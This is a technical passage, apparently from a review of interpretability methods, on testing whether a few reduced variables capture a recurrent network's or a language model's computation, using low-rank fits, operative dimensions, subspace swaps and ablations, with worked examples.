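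Valente and colleagues also tested the method on networks of 512 units whose low-rank weights they knew. The fitted trajectories were accurate, with R² between 0.91 and 0.98 on four tasks, but the fitted weights correlated with the true ones at only 0.39 to 0.57. Much of the discrepancy is harmless, because any part of n at right angles to the patterns m and the input patterns has no effect on the dynamics. After they removed those parts, the correlation rose to between 0.93 and 0.99 on three tasks and to 0.63 on the delayed comparison task. The individual weights of a fitted network are therefore not a reliable guide to the true weights.

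A more serious worry is that the imitation could produce the same activity in a different way from the original. Valente and colleagues tested for this by silencing units. They used the weights of the rank-one imitation to identify two groups of units, and found that silencing either group impaired performance in one context but not in the other. Silencing the same units in the original network caused the same selective failures. This is strong evidence that the two networks work in the same way, since the imitation was fitted without any data from silenced units. The two groups did not stand out in the original network's weights.

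The required rank depends on the task. When a network had to recall the K-th most recent item in a sequence, the rank grew in proportion to K. The fit also does not determine the axes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Factorized Low-Rank RNN Framework for Uncovering Independent Neural Latent Dynamics* that any invertible mixture of the variables describes the activity equally well. On simulated data, the methods they compared all reconstructed the activity with an R² of about 0.85 but recovered different variables.

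### Operative dimensions

Krause and colleagues kept the original weights, which low-rank fitting discards, and looked for the parts that matter. They first split the weight matrix into components and rebuilt the network from the k strongest. They counted a rebuilt network as performing like the original if its error was at most four times as large. Meeting this standard took 88 of the 100 components in an example network for context-dependent integration and 86 in an example for sine waves.

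Strength is misleading because a component's effect also depends on the activity. The network multiplies the list of unit outputs, r, by the weights to get the recurrent input Wr. Component i contributes

sᵢ wᵢ (vᵢ · r)

to that input, where vᵢ is the pattern of activity that the component responds to, wᵢ is the pattern in which it drives the units, and sᵢ is its strength. The variance of the weights takes account only of sᵢ. Suppose two components have strengths 3 and 1, and the activity overlaps with their patterns v by 0.01 and 1. The stronger component then holds 90% of the variance in the weights but contributes only 0.03 to the input, while the weaker one contributes 1.

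Adding a component could even make the rebuilt network fail. With 60 components, the example network for context-dependent integration closely followed the original trajectories in one context, which end at one of two places depending on the choice. With 61, all of these trajectories ended at the same place. To find out why, Krause and colleagues removed the inputs and the noise, started both rebuilt networks at the slow points of the original, and compared how their activity evolved. It differed substantially only in the region that the activity crosses at the start of a trial. This difference sent the trials for one choice the wrong way, and the network could not correct them later. The original network also contains the 61st component, but there the components missing from the rebuilt one presumably offset its effect.

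A small local change can thus have a large effect on the overall error, so Krause and colleagues' algorithm measures the local changes directly.

1. Choose more than 100 states, spread evenly along the average trajectories for all task conditions.
2. At each state, find the direction a whose removal from the weights changes the next state the most. To remove it, replace W with W − a(aᵀW), so that the recurrent input can no longer push the network along a. Then look for the next such direction at right angles to a, and so on.
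3. Multiply each direction by the size of the change it made, collect the directions from all the states in one matrix, and compute that matrix's principal components. These are the operative dimensions.
4. Rebuild the weights from the first k operative dimensions and run the network.

In step 2, removing a direction a changes the next state in proportion to the overlap between a and the recurrent input Wr. The direction with the largest effect at a given state is therefore that of Wr, and removing any direction at right angles to Wr has no effect at that state. So the operative dimensions are the principal components of the recurrent input during the task (without subtracting its mean), ranked by how much the weights drive the network along them.

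These are the column dimensions, which describe the patterns the weights can produce. Krause and colleagues used a similar procedure to find row dimensions, which describe the patterns the weights respond to. For context-dependent integration, 15 column dimensions or 27 row dimensions restored the original performance. The sine-wave networks needed 29 column dimensions or 41 row dimensions. As Krause and colleagues added dimensions, the rebuilt networks also followed the original trajectories more closely, which is a stricter requirement than producing the right output.

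The ordering does not rank the dimensions by usefulness, however. Adding the first few often made performance worse, because they matter mostly late in a trial and cannot sustain the activity needed early on. The results also depend on the states chosen in step 1. Dimensions computed from random states, or from too few states along the trajectories, worked much worse.

A network rebuilt from 15 column dimensions has rank 15, so apart from noise it reduces to 15 recurrent variables and its smoothed inputs. That is far fewer than the original 100 units, but still too many to work through by hand. Valente and colleagues needed only one recurrent variable for the same kind of task, though their networks and standard of accuracy were different. They also used low-rank fitting, which can adjust all the weights to compensate for the lower rank, whereas the operative method only deletes dimensions.

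### Curved surfaces attached to fixed points

Activity that stays close to a curve can span many linear dimensions, so Marraffa and colleagues describe the curve itself. Like Sussillo and Barak, they start from a fixed point and its Jacobian, whose eigenvalues give the rate at which activity grows or decays along each direction. They look for a wide gap between the rates of the few directions that grow or decay slowest and the rates of the rest. Activity along the rest dies out first, so the growing or slowly decaying directions are candidates for the reduced variables.

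In a linear network, these directions would span an invariant subspace. A spectral submanifold is the nonlinear version of that subspace, the smoothest invariant surface tangent to it at the fixed point. Such a surface exists as long as certain whole-number relations do not hold among the eigenvalues. Marraffa and colleagues simulate the network and use the program SSMLearn to fit two sets of polynomials to the trajectories. One set gives the activity of every unit as a function of the reduced variables, and the other gives the rate at which those variables change.

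They applied this to a 100-unit network for context-dependent integration. While the signals are on, the network has a fixed point with one unstable direction, so a single reduced variable η is enough:

dη/dt = a₁η + a₂η² + a₃η³ + a₄η⁴ + a₅η⁵

This equation has a stable resting point for each choice and an unstable one in between. The choice depends on which side of the unstable point η starts, and changing the relevant signal moves that point. A network of 100 units thus reduces to a one-dimensional bistable system. On test trajectories, the mean distance from the fitted curve was about 0.007, and the reduced model's predictions, which start once the fast activity has died out, had a mean error of about 0.03.

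The method also led Marraffa and colleagues to revise two earlier interpretations. Before the signals begin, the decision network's slow points lie along a curve that other researchers had described as a line attractor. Marraffa and colleagues found a single stable fixed point there, with activity moving slowly towards it along the curve. They also found that the supposed ring attractor in a 256-unit network that stores an angle contains one stable and one unstable fixed point, joined by two paths that form a ring. Activity drifts along these paths towards the stable point, so the network cannot hold an arbitrary angle forever.

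Accuracy varied between tasks. In the memory network, the mean distance from the surface was on the order of 0.01 and the prediction error on the order of 0.1. A two-variable model of a 100-unit sine-wave network oscillated at 1.92 Hz, compared with 1.91 Hz for the network itself. The model's surface was close to the network's trajectories, at a mean distance of about 0.02, but the prediction error was about 0.5. The reduced model is therefore much better evidence about the network's frequency than about its exact path.

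The method requires the analyst to know at least roughly where a fixed point is. The models assume constant inputs, so Marraffa and colleagues treat the periods before and after the signals begin as two separate systems. Their extension to noise requires small, bounded noise, and they discard random draws more than three standard deviations from the mean.

Marraffa and colleagues also could not fit one polynomial model to the whole range of the relevant signal. As that signal passes through zero, fixed points appear or disappear in pairs four times, so the fixed point a model is attached to can vanish. An attracting curve persists throughout, but different signal strengths need different models. They call the potential of their method "virtually unlimited", but three networks trained on simple tasks are weak evidence for that claim.

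### Distilling the variables into a tiny network

The last procedure turns the reduced variables into a network. Distillation trains a small network to reproduce the behaviour of a larger one. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* credits Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2020) with combining distillation with dimension reduction. They took a recurrent network trained on an inference task designed for mice and reduced it to a circuit of two latent variables.

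A circuit of two units has only four recurrent weights, so a person can inspect all of them. It also receives nothing from the complement, so if it can reproduce the two variables over whole trials from their initial values and the task input alone, this is direct evidence that the variables are autonomous for those inputs. But the circuit is trained separately, so its mechanism may differ from the original network's. Like the low-rank imitation, it therefore needs to be tested against interventions on the original network.

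### Four checks on a candidate

A model can match the network's motion everywhere in a subspace and still fail, because activity outside the subspace can interfere with the motion inside it. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Lambiotte and Goriely (2026) encountered this problem in *Embedding stochastic dynamics in latent manifolds of recurrent neural networks* when designing networks with a chosen motion in a subspace, so they used low-rank weights and confined the noise to the subspace. An ordinary trained network has no such constraints, so one has to test for this interference.

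The simplest test is to start the reduced model from a measured state, give it the network's inputs, and compare its trajectory with the network's without correcting it along the way. Predicting one step at a time from measured states is too easy a test. In the two-unit network, the rule "multiply by 0.9" is only slightly off at each step, but the errors add up. An error that builds up gradually suggests leakage. If the error is large at first and then fades, the activity had probably not yet reached the attracting surface. If the model goes to the wrong endpoint, it has misplaced the boundary between two outcomes. Comparing each condition separately is best, because an average can hide such a failure. The network that Krause and colleagues rebuilt from 61 components still got one of the two choices right.

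A second check is to replace the complement in the original network, at every step, with the value that the reduced description predicts. For a curved surface, this value changes with the reduced variables. Setting the complement to zero instead can push units into an unusual part of their nonlinear function, which can disrupt the network even when the reduction is good. If the trajectory changes or performance drops after the replacement, the complement affected the computation in a way that the description omits. For instance, Hawes and Nolan's network stopped correcting location errors when they kept only the two strongest modes.

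Passing this check shows the reduced variables are sufficient, but it does not rule out leakage. In the two-unit network, the second unit influences the first, yet holding the second in its usual proportion to the first still gives exactly the right rule for the first.

To test whether the complement influences the reduced variables, one can run two copies of the network with the same inputs and noise, and disturb the complement in one copy while initially leaving its reduced variables unchanged. If the complement returns to normal and the reduced variables never diverge between the copies, the reduced variables are autonomous for disturbances of that kind. If the complement returns to normal but the reduced variables have shifted, as in the two-unit network, there is leakage. If the disturbance persists or grows, the description is probably missing a variable.

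The direction of the disturbance matters as much as its size. If a 100-unit network has two reduced variables, its complement has 98 dimensions. A random direction in the complement typically has an overlap of only about 0.1 with any particular direction there, so random disturbances can easily miss one that affects the reduced variables. A better test uses the Jacobian to find the directions in the complement with the greatest effect on the reduced variables, and disturbs the network along those. The size of the disturbance should then increase in small steps, as in Sussillo and Barak's experiment with pulses, to find the size at which the reduced description fails.

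The final test uses inputs that played no part in finding the variables. The reduced model should reproduce the original network's behaviour on them, including its mistakes. If the network fails on a new input but the reduced model still gives the right answer, the reduced model describes the task better than it describes the network.

This test is harder when the inputs are less like those used for fitting. Valente and colleagues also fitted low-rank networks to recordings from two monkeys, leaving out eight of the 72 task conditions. The rank-one networks reached an R² on those eight conditions of 0.66 for one monkey and 0.57 for the other. This is a fairly mild test, since the fit still included many similar conditions.

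Krause and colleagues computed operative dimensions from one context only, and the network rebuilt from them performed poorly in the other context. But dimensions computed from trials with one choice worked comparatively well on trials with the other choice. Someone who studied only one context could have found a small set of variables that passed every test there and not noticed that the network uses largely different parts of its weights in the other context.

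## Testing a subspace in a language model by changing its contents

The checks on recurrent networks run one update rule forward for many steps. A transformer has no such rule, so people who study language models usually change the activity in a subspace partway through the network and see what happens to the next token. If the output changes as predicted, the subspace has some control over the output. Most published tests measure only this effect, so they don't show that the subspace's contents evolve on their own.

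### Autonomy from one layer to the next

Let h be a token's residual stream at one layer and h′ its stream at the next, with reduced variables z = Qh and z′ = Q′h′. If the layer were linear, so that h′ = Wh, the variables would be autonomous when some small matrix L satisfies

Q′W = LQ

This is the same condition as for a recurrent network, except that Q′ may differ from Q, since the same few quantities can lie along different directions in each layer.

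That freedom makes autonomy easier to achieve. In a fully linear network, one can take any few readings of the last layer, trace them back by setting Q = Q′W at each layer, and get exactly autonomous variables. Nonlinear functions and attention prevent this in a real transformer. An attention head uses the streams of the current and earlier tokens to compute how much to copy from each one. To avoid leakage, the reduced variables of all those tokens must therefore determine both how much the head copies from each token and what it copies.

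It is much easier for a subspace to control the output than to evolve on its own. Suppose one layer holds two quantities, a and b, and the next computes the output a′ = a + 0.5b. One input gives a = 1 and b = 2, so the output is 2. Another gives a = 5 and b = 2, so the output is 6. Moving a from the second input into the first changes the output from 2 to 6, as if a alone determined it. The result matches the second input's output only because both inputs have the same b. The output depends on a + 0.5b, which is the autonomous variable at the first layer.

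### Removing, keeping and swapping

Let P be the matrix that projects the stream onto the subspace. There are three common interventions.

- **Ablation** removes the activity in the subspace by replacing h with h − Ph. If performance drops, the network probably needed something there.
- **Isolation** keeps only the subspace by replacing h with Ph. If performance holds up, the network could manage without the complement at that layer and token.
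- **An interchange intervention** swaps the contents. Run the network on a source input and record its stream. Then run it on a base input up to the same layer and token, replace h with h + P(h_source − h), and let the run continue. Compare the output with the prediction of a high-level model of the task.

Setting activity to zero can produce abnormal states, as it can in a recurrent network. Transformers also rescale the residual stream before most components read it, so deleting a large part of the stream amplifies the rest. A swap uses only values from real runs, although it may combine them in a new way.

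For example, suppose a stream has two coordinates. A quantity v lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8), another quantity w lies along (−0.8, 0.6), and later layers output v + w.

| | v | w | Stream | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 2 | (−1, 2) | 3 |
| Source | 5 | 3 | (0.6, 5.8) | 8 |
| Base with v from the source | 5 | 2 | (1.4, 5.2) | 7 |

The source stream exceeds the base stream by (1.6, 3.8), and the part of this difference along (0.6, 0.8) has length 4. Adding 4 × (0.6, 0.8) to the base stream gives (1.4, 5.2) and an output of 7. Neither input produces 7 on its own, so this test is stronger than one where the swap should reproduce the source's output. Swapping the second coordinate instead would change both v and w and give an output of 8.32.

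### Learning which directions to swap

In practice nobody knows the directions in advance. Distributed alignment search finds them by gradient descent, a method that Geiger and colleagues introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) writes it as a rotation, z = Qh, after which a block of neighbouring coordinates should hold one high-level variable. One swaps that block and rotates back. Equivalently, one learns a matrix R with k perpendicular columns of length one, sets P = RRᵀ, and minimises

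−Σ log p(correct counterfactual answer, after replacing h with h + RRᵀ(h_source − h))

The sum runs over many pairs of inputs, and the high-level model supplies the correct answer for each. The network's weights stay fixed, so the search changes only the choice of subspace.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's answer matches the high-level model's. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score on every variable means that interventions have the same effect in the network and in the high-level model, a relation called causal abstraction.

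The analyst also has to choose the size of the subspace, for example by repeating the search with different sizes and keeping the best. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) instead learns a mask along with the rotation, with values between 0 and 1 that set how much of each coordinate comes from the source. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a more general version that allows any invertible mapping in place of the rotation and reserves an extra subspace for activity that doesn't affect behaviour. The mapping still needs limits, because an unrestricted nonlinear one can match any network to any algorithm.

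The search can find a wrong direction if it has too few examples. For the pair in the table, two directions give exactly 7. One is the direction of v, and the other mixes v and w in the ratio 3 to 5. With a second source that has v = 2 and w = 6, the direction of v gives the correct answer, 4, but the mixed direction gives about 8.4.

A perfect score also does not determine what the subspace contains. In the first experiments with the method, Geiger and colleagues found perfect alignments for two yes-or-no variables, one for whether two things were equal and one for whether one word entailed another. The entailment representation broke down into parts that encoded the identities of the words, but the equality representation did not break down any further.

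### Two subspaces that steer a language model

Gurnee and colleagues changed the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku by swapping in the average activity for another count, so they did not need to learn directions. They made the swap at three adjacent early layers and at the last two tokens, keeping the earlier token's count six characters behind the later one's, as in the original text. Attention heads also take input from earlier tokens, so changing only the last token would have given the heads two inconsistent counts.

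Gurnee and colleagues ran the test with the whole average vectors and again with only the part in the six-dimensional count subspace. That part alone was enough to change the line breaks. Each replacement value was an average from real text, so the swap moved activity from one point to another on the curved set of counts. The researchers warn that a subspace found with principal components may also hold unrelated features, and that deleting the subspace would destroy them. They consider the deletion justified here because the count subspace is active on most tokens.

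The computation also requires the line width, which the model represents separately from the count. In the residual stream, the cosine similarity between the vectors for counts and widths peaks at about 0.25 (1 would mean the same direction). After certain attention heads apply their weights, the peak is close to 1, with each count aligned to a slightly larger width. These heads therefore attend strongly to the end of the previous line when the current line is nearly full.

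Several heads do this with different offsets. Their combined output represents the number of characters remaining, and two dimensions capture 92% of its variance. Changing the contents of this smaller subspace also changes the line breaks. Near the end of the network, the characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary distinguished line breaks from other tokens with an AUC of 0.91 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

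This is good evidence for a chain of reduced variables whose directions and number change with depth. The attention weights show how one subspace helps determine the next. But both sets of swaps measured only the effect on the prediction of a line break. A direct test of autonomy would change the count and check whether the characters-remaining subspace takes the value that the new count implies, then change the complement and check that the value in that subspace stays the same.

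In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for one subspace that persists across the layers of Llama-3.1 70B, an 80-layer model from Meta. They gave the model descriptions and asked for the matching words, such as "moon" for a natural satellite of the Earth. With 24 worked examples in the prompt, the model got 88% right. They then chose a separate set of directions in each layer so that the activity along them agreed as closely as possible across layers.

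From the middle layers onwards, activity in these subspaces was almost perfectly correlated from layer to layer, although the directions gradually changed. An autonomous set of variables could produce this pattern, but the correlation alone doesn't establish autonomy, because the complement could also produce it by repeatedly rewriting the same information into the subspace.

Xu and colleagues used all three interventions:

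- For the swaps, they corrupted part of the prompt and restored only the subspace from a clean run. With corrupted example descriptions, this recovered 91% of the lost log-probability of the correct word at about layer 40. With a corrupted final description, it recovered 98% at about layer 42 and still 82% at layer 78. Random subspaces of the same size recovered much less.
- Ablation lowered the log-probability of the correct word by more than 1 at the worst layers, which means its probability fell to less than 37% of its previous value. Performance did not collapse, which Xu and colleagues attribute to redundancy or compensating pathways.
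- Isolation kept performance close to the original at most layers and failed only near the end.

They also tested whether the subspace works the same way in prompts with different examples. They measured the difference between two concepts in one prompt, rotated it into the directions used in another, and added it there. They fitted the rotation on some concepts and tested it on others. At layer 44, this raised the log-probability of the new word relative to the old one by about 17, nearly as much as a swap within the same prompt. A subspace that only stored the answers to particular prompts probably would not transfer this well.

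The isolation result is weaker than a demonstration of autonomy. Xu and colleagues studied the stream of the last token, and later attention heads can still fetch information from the full streams of earlier tokens. Also, as with recurrent networks, a subspace can be sufficient and still receive leakage.

### When removal and other tests disagree

A swap can have a large effect even when ablation has little. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) derives why this happens for components that add their contributions to the stream. A swap changes the output by the difference between a component's contributions on two inputs, while ablation changes it by the component's whole contribution on one input, and neither amount limits the other.

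Suppose a network answers yes when a total is positive, and the total is −2 plus the contributions of two components. On input A each component contributes 2.5, so the total is 3. On input B each contributes 0.5, so the total is −1. Replacing either component's value on B with its value on A raises the total to 1 and changes the answer to yes. Removing either component lowers the total to 0.5 on A and −1.5 on B, so neither answer changes. Each component would therefore seem to control the answer when swapped but seem dispensable when ablated. This can happen in any network with redundant components, even if no other component changes its output in response to the removal.

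Ablation can also fail to show that a network uses a variable if the ablation is done at the wrong point. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on strings of nested brackets. To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The base task had 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The trained networks predicted 98% to 100% of closing brackets correctly when the two brackets were at least ten positions apart.

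Probes on the residual stream could also partly recover nesting depth and the distance between brackets in the nested structure. Their predictions correlated with the true values at 0.67 for depth but only 0.35 for distance. The distance probe's R² was −0.17, so its predictions were worse than guessing the average every time. In harder versions of the task, depth was easier to decode, with an R² between 0.71 and 0.89.

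Removing the depth directions did not reduce accuracy in the harder versions. For distance, Sharma and colleagues compared ablating the probe's subspace with ablating random subspaces in a network whose residual stream had 64 dimensions.

| Dimensions removed | Accuracy lost, distance subspace | Accuracy lost, random subspace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
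| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

By contrast, blocking the second layer's attention to the matching opening bracket reduced accuracy by 0.967 in the harder versions, while blocking a random attention link reduced it by 0.014. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the network depends far more on this attention to the matching bracket than on the decoded directions.

An experiment in their appendix complicates the conclusion. An attention head computes how strongly to attend to each token by comparing two vectors, a query from the current token and a key from the other. When Sharma and colleagues removed the probe's directions from the queries and keys, attention to the correct bracket fell by between 0.78 and 0.89, from close to 1. The directions therefore seem to help the head find the bracket. One likely explanation for the earlier result is that the probes read the stream after the final layer, when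 the head has already fetched the bracket. The size of the effect is hard to interpret because they don't report the effect of removing random directions from the queries and keys, and removing random directions from the stream did a lot of damage.

The location can also vary between networks. One network that Sharma and colleagues trained from a different starting point used attention in the first layer to find the bracket, so testing only the second layer would have missed its mechanism.

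The conclusion an ablation study supports also depends on what it measures. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, looked for a subspace that distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones in 11 language models. When they erased it, the accuracy of a detector that reads the models' activity dropped to chance. This shows that the information was removed, but not that the models had been using it. Their other tests address whether the models used it more directly. Pushing activity along the direction changed the rate of false answers by 9.1 percentage points in one model, and distributed alignment search found that at most five dimensions carried the causal effect.

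### Swaps that work through an unused direction

A successful swap can rely on a direction that plays no part in the network's normal operation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda call this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). For a swap to work, the two inputs must differ along the chosen direction, and changing the activity along it must affect the output. A single direction can meet both conditions by combining a component that differs between the inputs but doesn't affect the output with another that affects the output but barely differs between the inputs.

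Their example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input x. The units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second could change the output but is always zero, so only the third carries x to the output.

A base input of 1 gives hidden values (1, 0, 1), and a source input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Swapping the first unit alone or the second alone leaves the output at 1. Along the direction halfway between these two units, (1, 1, 0)/√2, the source exceeds the base by 4/√2, so swapping along it adds (2, 2, 0) to the base's hidden values. They become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for the source input, although the swap did not change the third unit, which normally carries the input.

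Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. They used distributed alignment search on the multilayer perceptron (MLP) of layer 8 to find one direction that encodes which name came first. Earlier work had found that this MLP, a block of hidden units, contributes little to the task. They measured a swap's effect by comparing the model's scores for the two names before and after it.

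| What they swapped | Reduction in the preference for the correct name |
|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% |
| The learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% |
| Only the part of it that can affect the output | 13.5% |
| The learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that can affect the output | 127.5% |

A value above 100% means the model now prefers the wrong name on average. The MLP has 3,072 hidden units but passes only 768 numbers on to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity have no effect. The learned direction lost most of its influence when Makelov and colleagues left out the part of it that lies in those dimensions. The direction in the residual stream lost little in the same test. The large effect of swapping one direction in the MLP is also suspicious because swapping all of the MLP's activity slightly strengthened the correct answer.

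They argue that the problem is probably common in MLPs between two components that communicate through the residual stream. They also show that a swap along one direction is approximately equivalent to a rank-one change to the weights. This could explain why such a change can alter a fact the model has learned even when it is made in a layer that doesn't store the fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept the algebra but reject the word "illusion". Activity normally varies partly along directions that later weights ignore, so even a genuine direction may have a component along them. In the three-unit network, everyone agrees that the third unit carries the input. The part of its direction that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that swapping only along this part gives an output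 of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the genuine direction.

That calculation depends on the length of the vector. The swap formula assumes a direction of length one, but (0, 0.4, 0.2) has length 0.45. After rescaling, the swap adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) and the output is 5. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the discrepancy larger, but in this example rescaling removes it. The illusory direction also passes the rescaled test, because only one direction in this hidden layer can affect the output. The toy network is therefore too small to show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating its hidden layer would give the illusory direction the role of the third unit.

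Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments on real models are more convincing. The swap in GPT-2's MLP changed the predicted name only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find the variable. They also point out that a small change in probability, from 0.505 to 0.5025, would count as roughly halving the preference. Makelov and colleagues address this kind of worry in their original paper, arguing that several components often share a signal and that three with an effect this large would be enough to change the answer. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted a direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. This is risky because, in the worked swap above, two different directions fitted one pair perfectly.

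When Wu and colleagues repeated the search on the name task, they reached 70% accuracy in the residual stream after layer 8, 48% in the output of that layer's attention, and 4% in its MLP. No single attention head exceeded about 0%, which suggests that the information is spread over several heads. Both groups thus find information about the name's position in the residual stream and little of it in the MLP. They disagree mainly about what to call a direction that works only under intervention. Wu and colleagues would treat it as a discovery about the network's latent causal structure. Such a direction still can't support a claim about which variables the network normally uses, since hidden values such as (3, 2, 1) never occur without intervention.

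### Learned swaps compared with random ones

Later work has measured more carefully how much a learned subspace adds. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, studied how models keep facts about reality separate from facts about a painting, a belief or an imagined situation. For example, a cup might be blue in reality and green in a painting. They swapped part of the stream at a later mention of the object and counted how often the model then gave the colour from the other context. They tested this on new examples in Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 36 layers.

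| Subspace swapped at layer 34 | Share of answers that changed to the other colour |
|---|---|
| One random direction | 58.3% |
| One direction from the difference between averages | 58.3% |
| One learned direction | 88.3% |
| Two learned dimensions | 96.7% |
| Four learned dimensions | 100% |

The hand-built direction changes 58% of answers, which would look like a partial success without the random direction in the first row for comparison. Steele and colleagues attribute the high random score to the other colour leaking through whichever direction they swap, and they count only the margin above that score as a result. Over three repetitions, swapping one learned direction changed an average of 96% of answers, compared with 56% for one random direction.

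A single random draw is also a poor baseline. In a related experiment, Steele and colleagues added a direction to the stream instead of swapping one. Three random directions, each added at the same layer, changed between 2% and 57% of answers. A hand-built direction changed 48%, which was within the range of 20 random directions.

Steele and colleagues then tested whether a subspace learned for one kind of context works for another. In Qwen, changing the contents of an eight-dimensional subspace trained on one kind changed 81% to 85% of answers for the others, compared with 28% to 38% for random subspaces of the same size. On a scale where 0 is the random score and 1 is the score on the original kind of context, the average was 0.73 in Qwen, 0.89 in Pythia-2.8b and 0.71 in Falcon3-3B. They had decided in advance that a score of at least 0.7 would count as a shared mechanism. Qwen and Falcon3-3B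 only just passed, and each had at least one repetition below the threshold.

The subspace in Qwen may also simply hold the answer instead of selecting which colour to retrieve. Steele and colleagues found that the attention heads that write the colours to the output are in layers 31 to 33, just before the layer where they made the swap. Falcon3 is better evidence because they intervened at layer 13, before the corresponding heads in layers 19 to 21. Intervening on one learned direction at that layer changed every answer, compared with 70% for the baseline.

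Another of their experiments shows that controlling one output can reveal little about the rest of the computation. They gave Qwen a rule that assigned objects to Anna or Ben by colour. A subspace trained to change the reported colour did so every time but never changed which person the model chose. A second subspace, trained to change the person, did so every time and also changed the reported colour in 32% of cases. If the first subspace had held the colour that the whole computation uses, changing it should have changed both answers.

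### Controls a reader should ask for

Someone who claims that a language model computes with a small subspace should report the following.

1. Results for many random subspaces of the same size, and for no swap at all. The random scores should come from the same texts, layer and tokens as the learned one, because the baseline can vary widely.
2. Results on new pairs of inputs, including some whose correct answer differs from both the base's and the source's, as in the worked swap.
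3. A swap of the whole component that contains the subspace. If it has less effect than swapping the subspace alone, the subspace may work through a direction that is normally inactive or whose effect another part normally cancels.
4. The range of normal activity, with the activity after the intervention marked on it. In an MLP, it also helps to repeat the swap without the part of the subspace that cannot affect the output.
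5. The results of ablation at several layers, including those before any attention head that might use the variable.
6. The effect on more than one output that should depend on the variable, such as a reported colour and a decision based on it.
7. The effect on the reduced variables at the next layer, if the claim is that they are autonomous.

To test whether the subspace evolves on its own, we can run a base text and a source text whose tokens line up one to one, then copy the subspace's contents at one layer from the source run into the base run at every token. The reduced variables at the next layer should then equal those in the source run. If we copy the complement instead, they should keep their values from the base run. In the example a′ = a + 0.5b, let the base have a = 1 and b = 2 and the source have a = 5 and b = 6. Copying a gives a′ = 6 instead of the source run's 8, and copying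 b gives a′ = 4 instead of the base run's 2. Both tests reveal that b affects a′, which a swap between inputs with the same b would miss.

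## Reading a mechanism off the reduced variables

Reduced variables that pass these tests let us predict what a network will do. To explain how it does a task, we also have to work out what each variable stands for and which part of the rule carries out each step. The explanation should account for the network's successes, its mistakes, the effects of damage and its behaviour on new inputs. Researchers have developed the most detailed explanations for two tasks, context-dependent integration and addition on a clock face.

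### Evidence stored as a position on a line

In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013), Mante, Sussillo and colleagues recorded neurons in macaques doing context-dependent integration, a task in which a cue marks one of two signals as relevant. They found that a trained recurrent network reproduced the dynamics of the neural population, and proposed that one dynamical process both selects the relevant signal and adds it up.

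Adding up evidence requires memory of the running total. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* explains that if evidence arrives in pulses, this total must stay constant between them. A line attractor allows this because activity can rest at any point on it.

Two variables are enough to show how a cue can select a signal. Let p be the position along the line and q the displacement away from it:

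dp/dt = kq

dq/dt = −q

When q is zero, nothing changes, so p can hold any value. Suppose a pulse of motion evidence adds 0.5 to p and 1 to q, while a pulse of colour evidence adds 0.5 to p and −1 to q. As q decays, it shifts p by k times q's starting value.

| Context | k | Motion pulse: first and lasting change in p | Colour pulse: first and lasting change in p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the motion | 0.5 | 0.5, then 1 | 0.5, then 0 |
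| Judge the colour | −0.5 | 0.5, then 0 | 0.5, then 1 |

Both pulses always reach the network and at first move p equally far. The cue changes only k, which determines whether p's later movement adds to the first step or cancels it. The lasting change is the dot product of the pulse with the selection vector, here (1, k). The combination p + kq stays constant between pulses, so it is exactly autonomous, while the evolution of p alone also depends on q.

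This account predicts errors when noise in the relevant signal pushes the total to the wrong side of zero. It also predicts interference from the irrelevant signal if the selection vector is slightly off. For example, with k = 0.4 in the motion context, each colour pulse leaves a lasting change of 0.1. The dot product relies on a linear approximation, so it may fail for pulses much stronger than those in training.

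The reduced equations don't explain how the cue changes k while the weights stay fixed. In a trained network, a constant cue can move units to steeper or flatter parts of their nonlinear function, which changes how strongly they affect one another. Identifying the units responsible requires examining the weights or intervening on units, as Valente and colleagues did when they silenced two groups that each mattered in one context.

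The cue could change the pulses instead of the selection vector. If k stays at 0.5 and an earlier stage reverses the second component of each pulse when the context changes, the lasting changes in p are the same as in the table. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted both kinds of model to recordings from monkeys. A model whose recurrent dynamics changed between contexts fitted as well as one whose inputs changed subtly. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* also reports that existing recordings can't separate the two mechanisms. They are easier to tell apart in an artificial network, where one can measure the inputs and the selection vector in each context.

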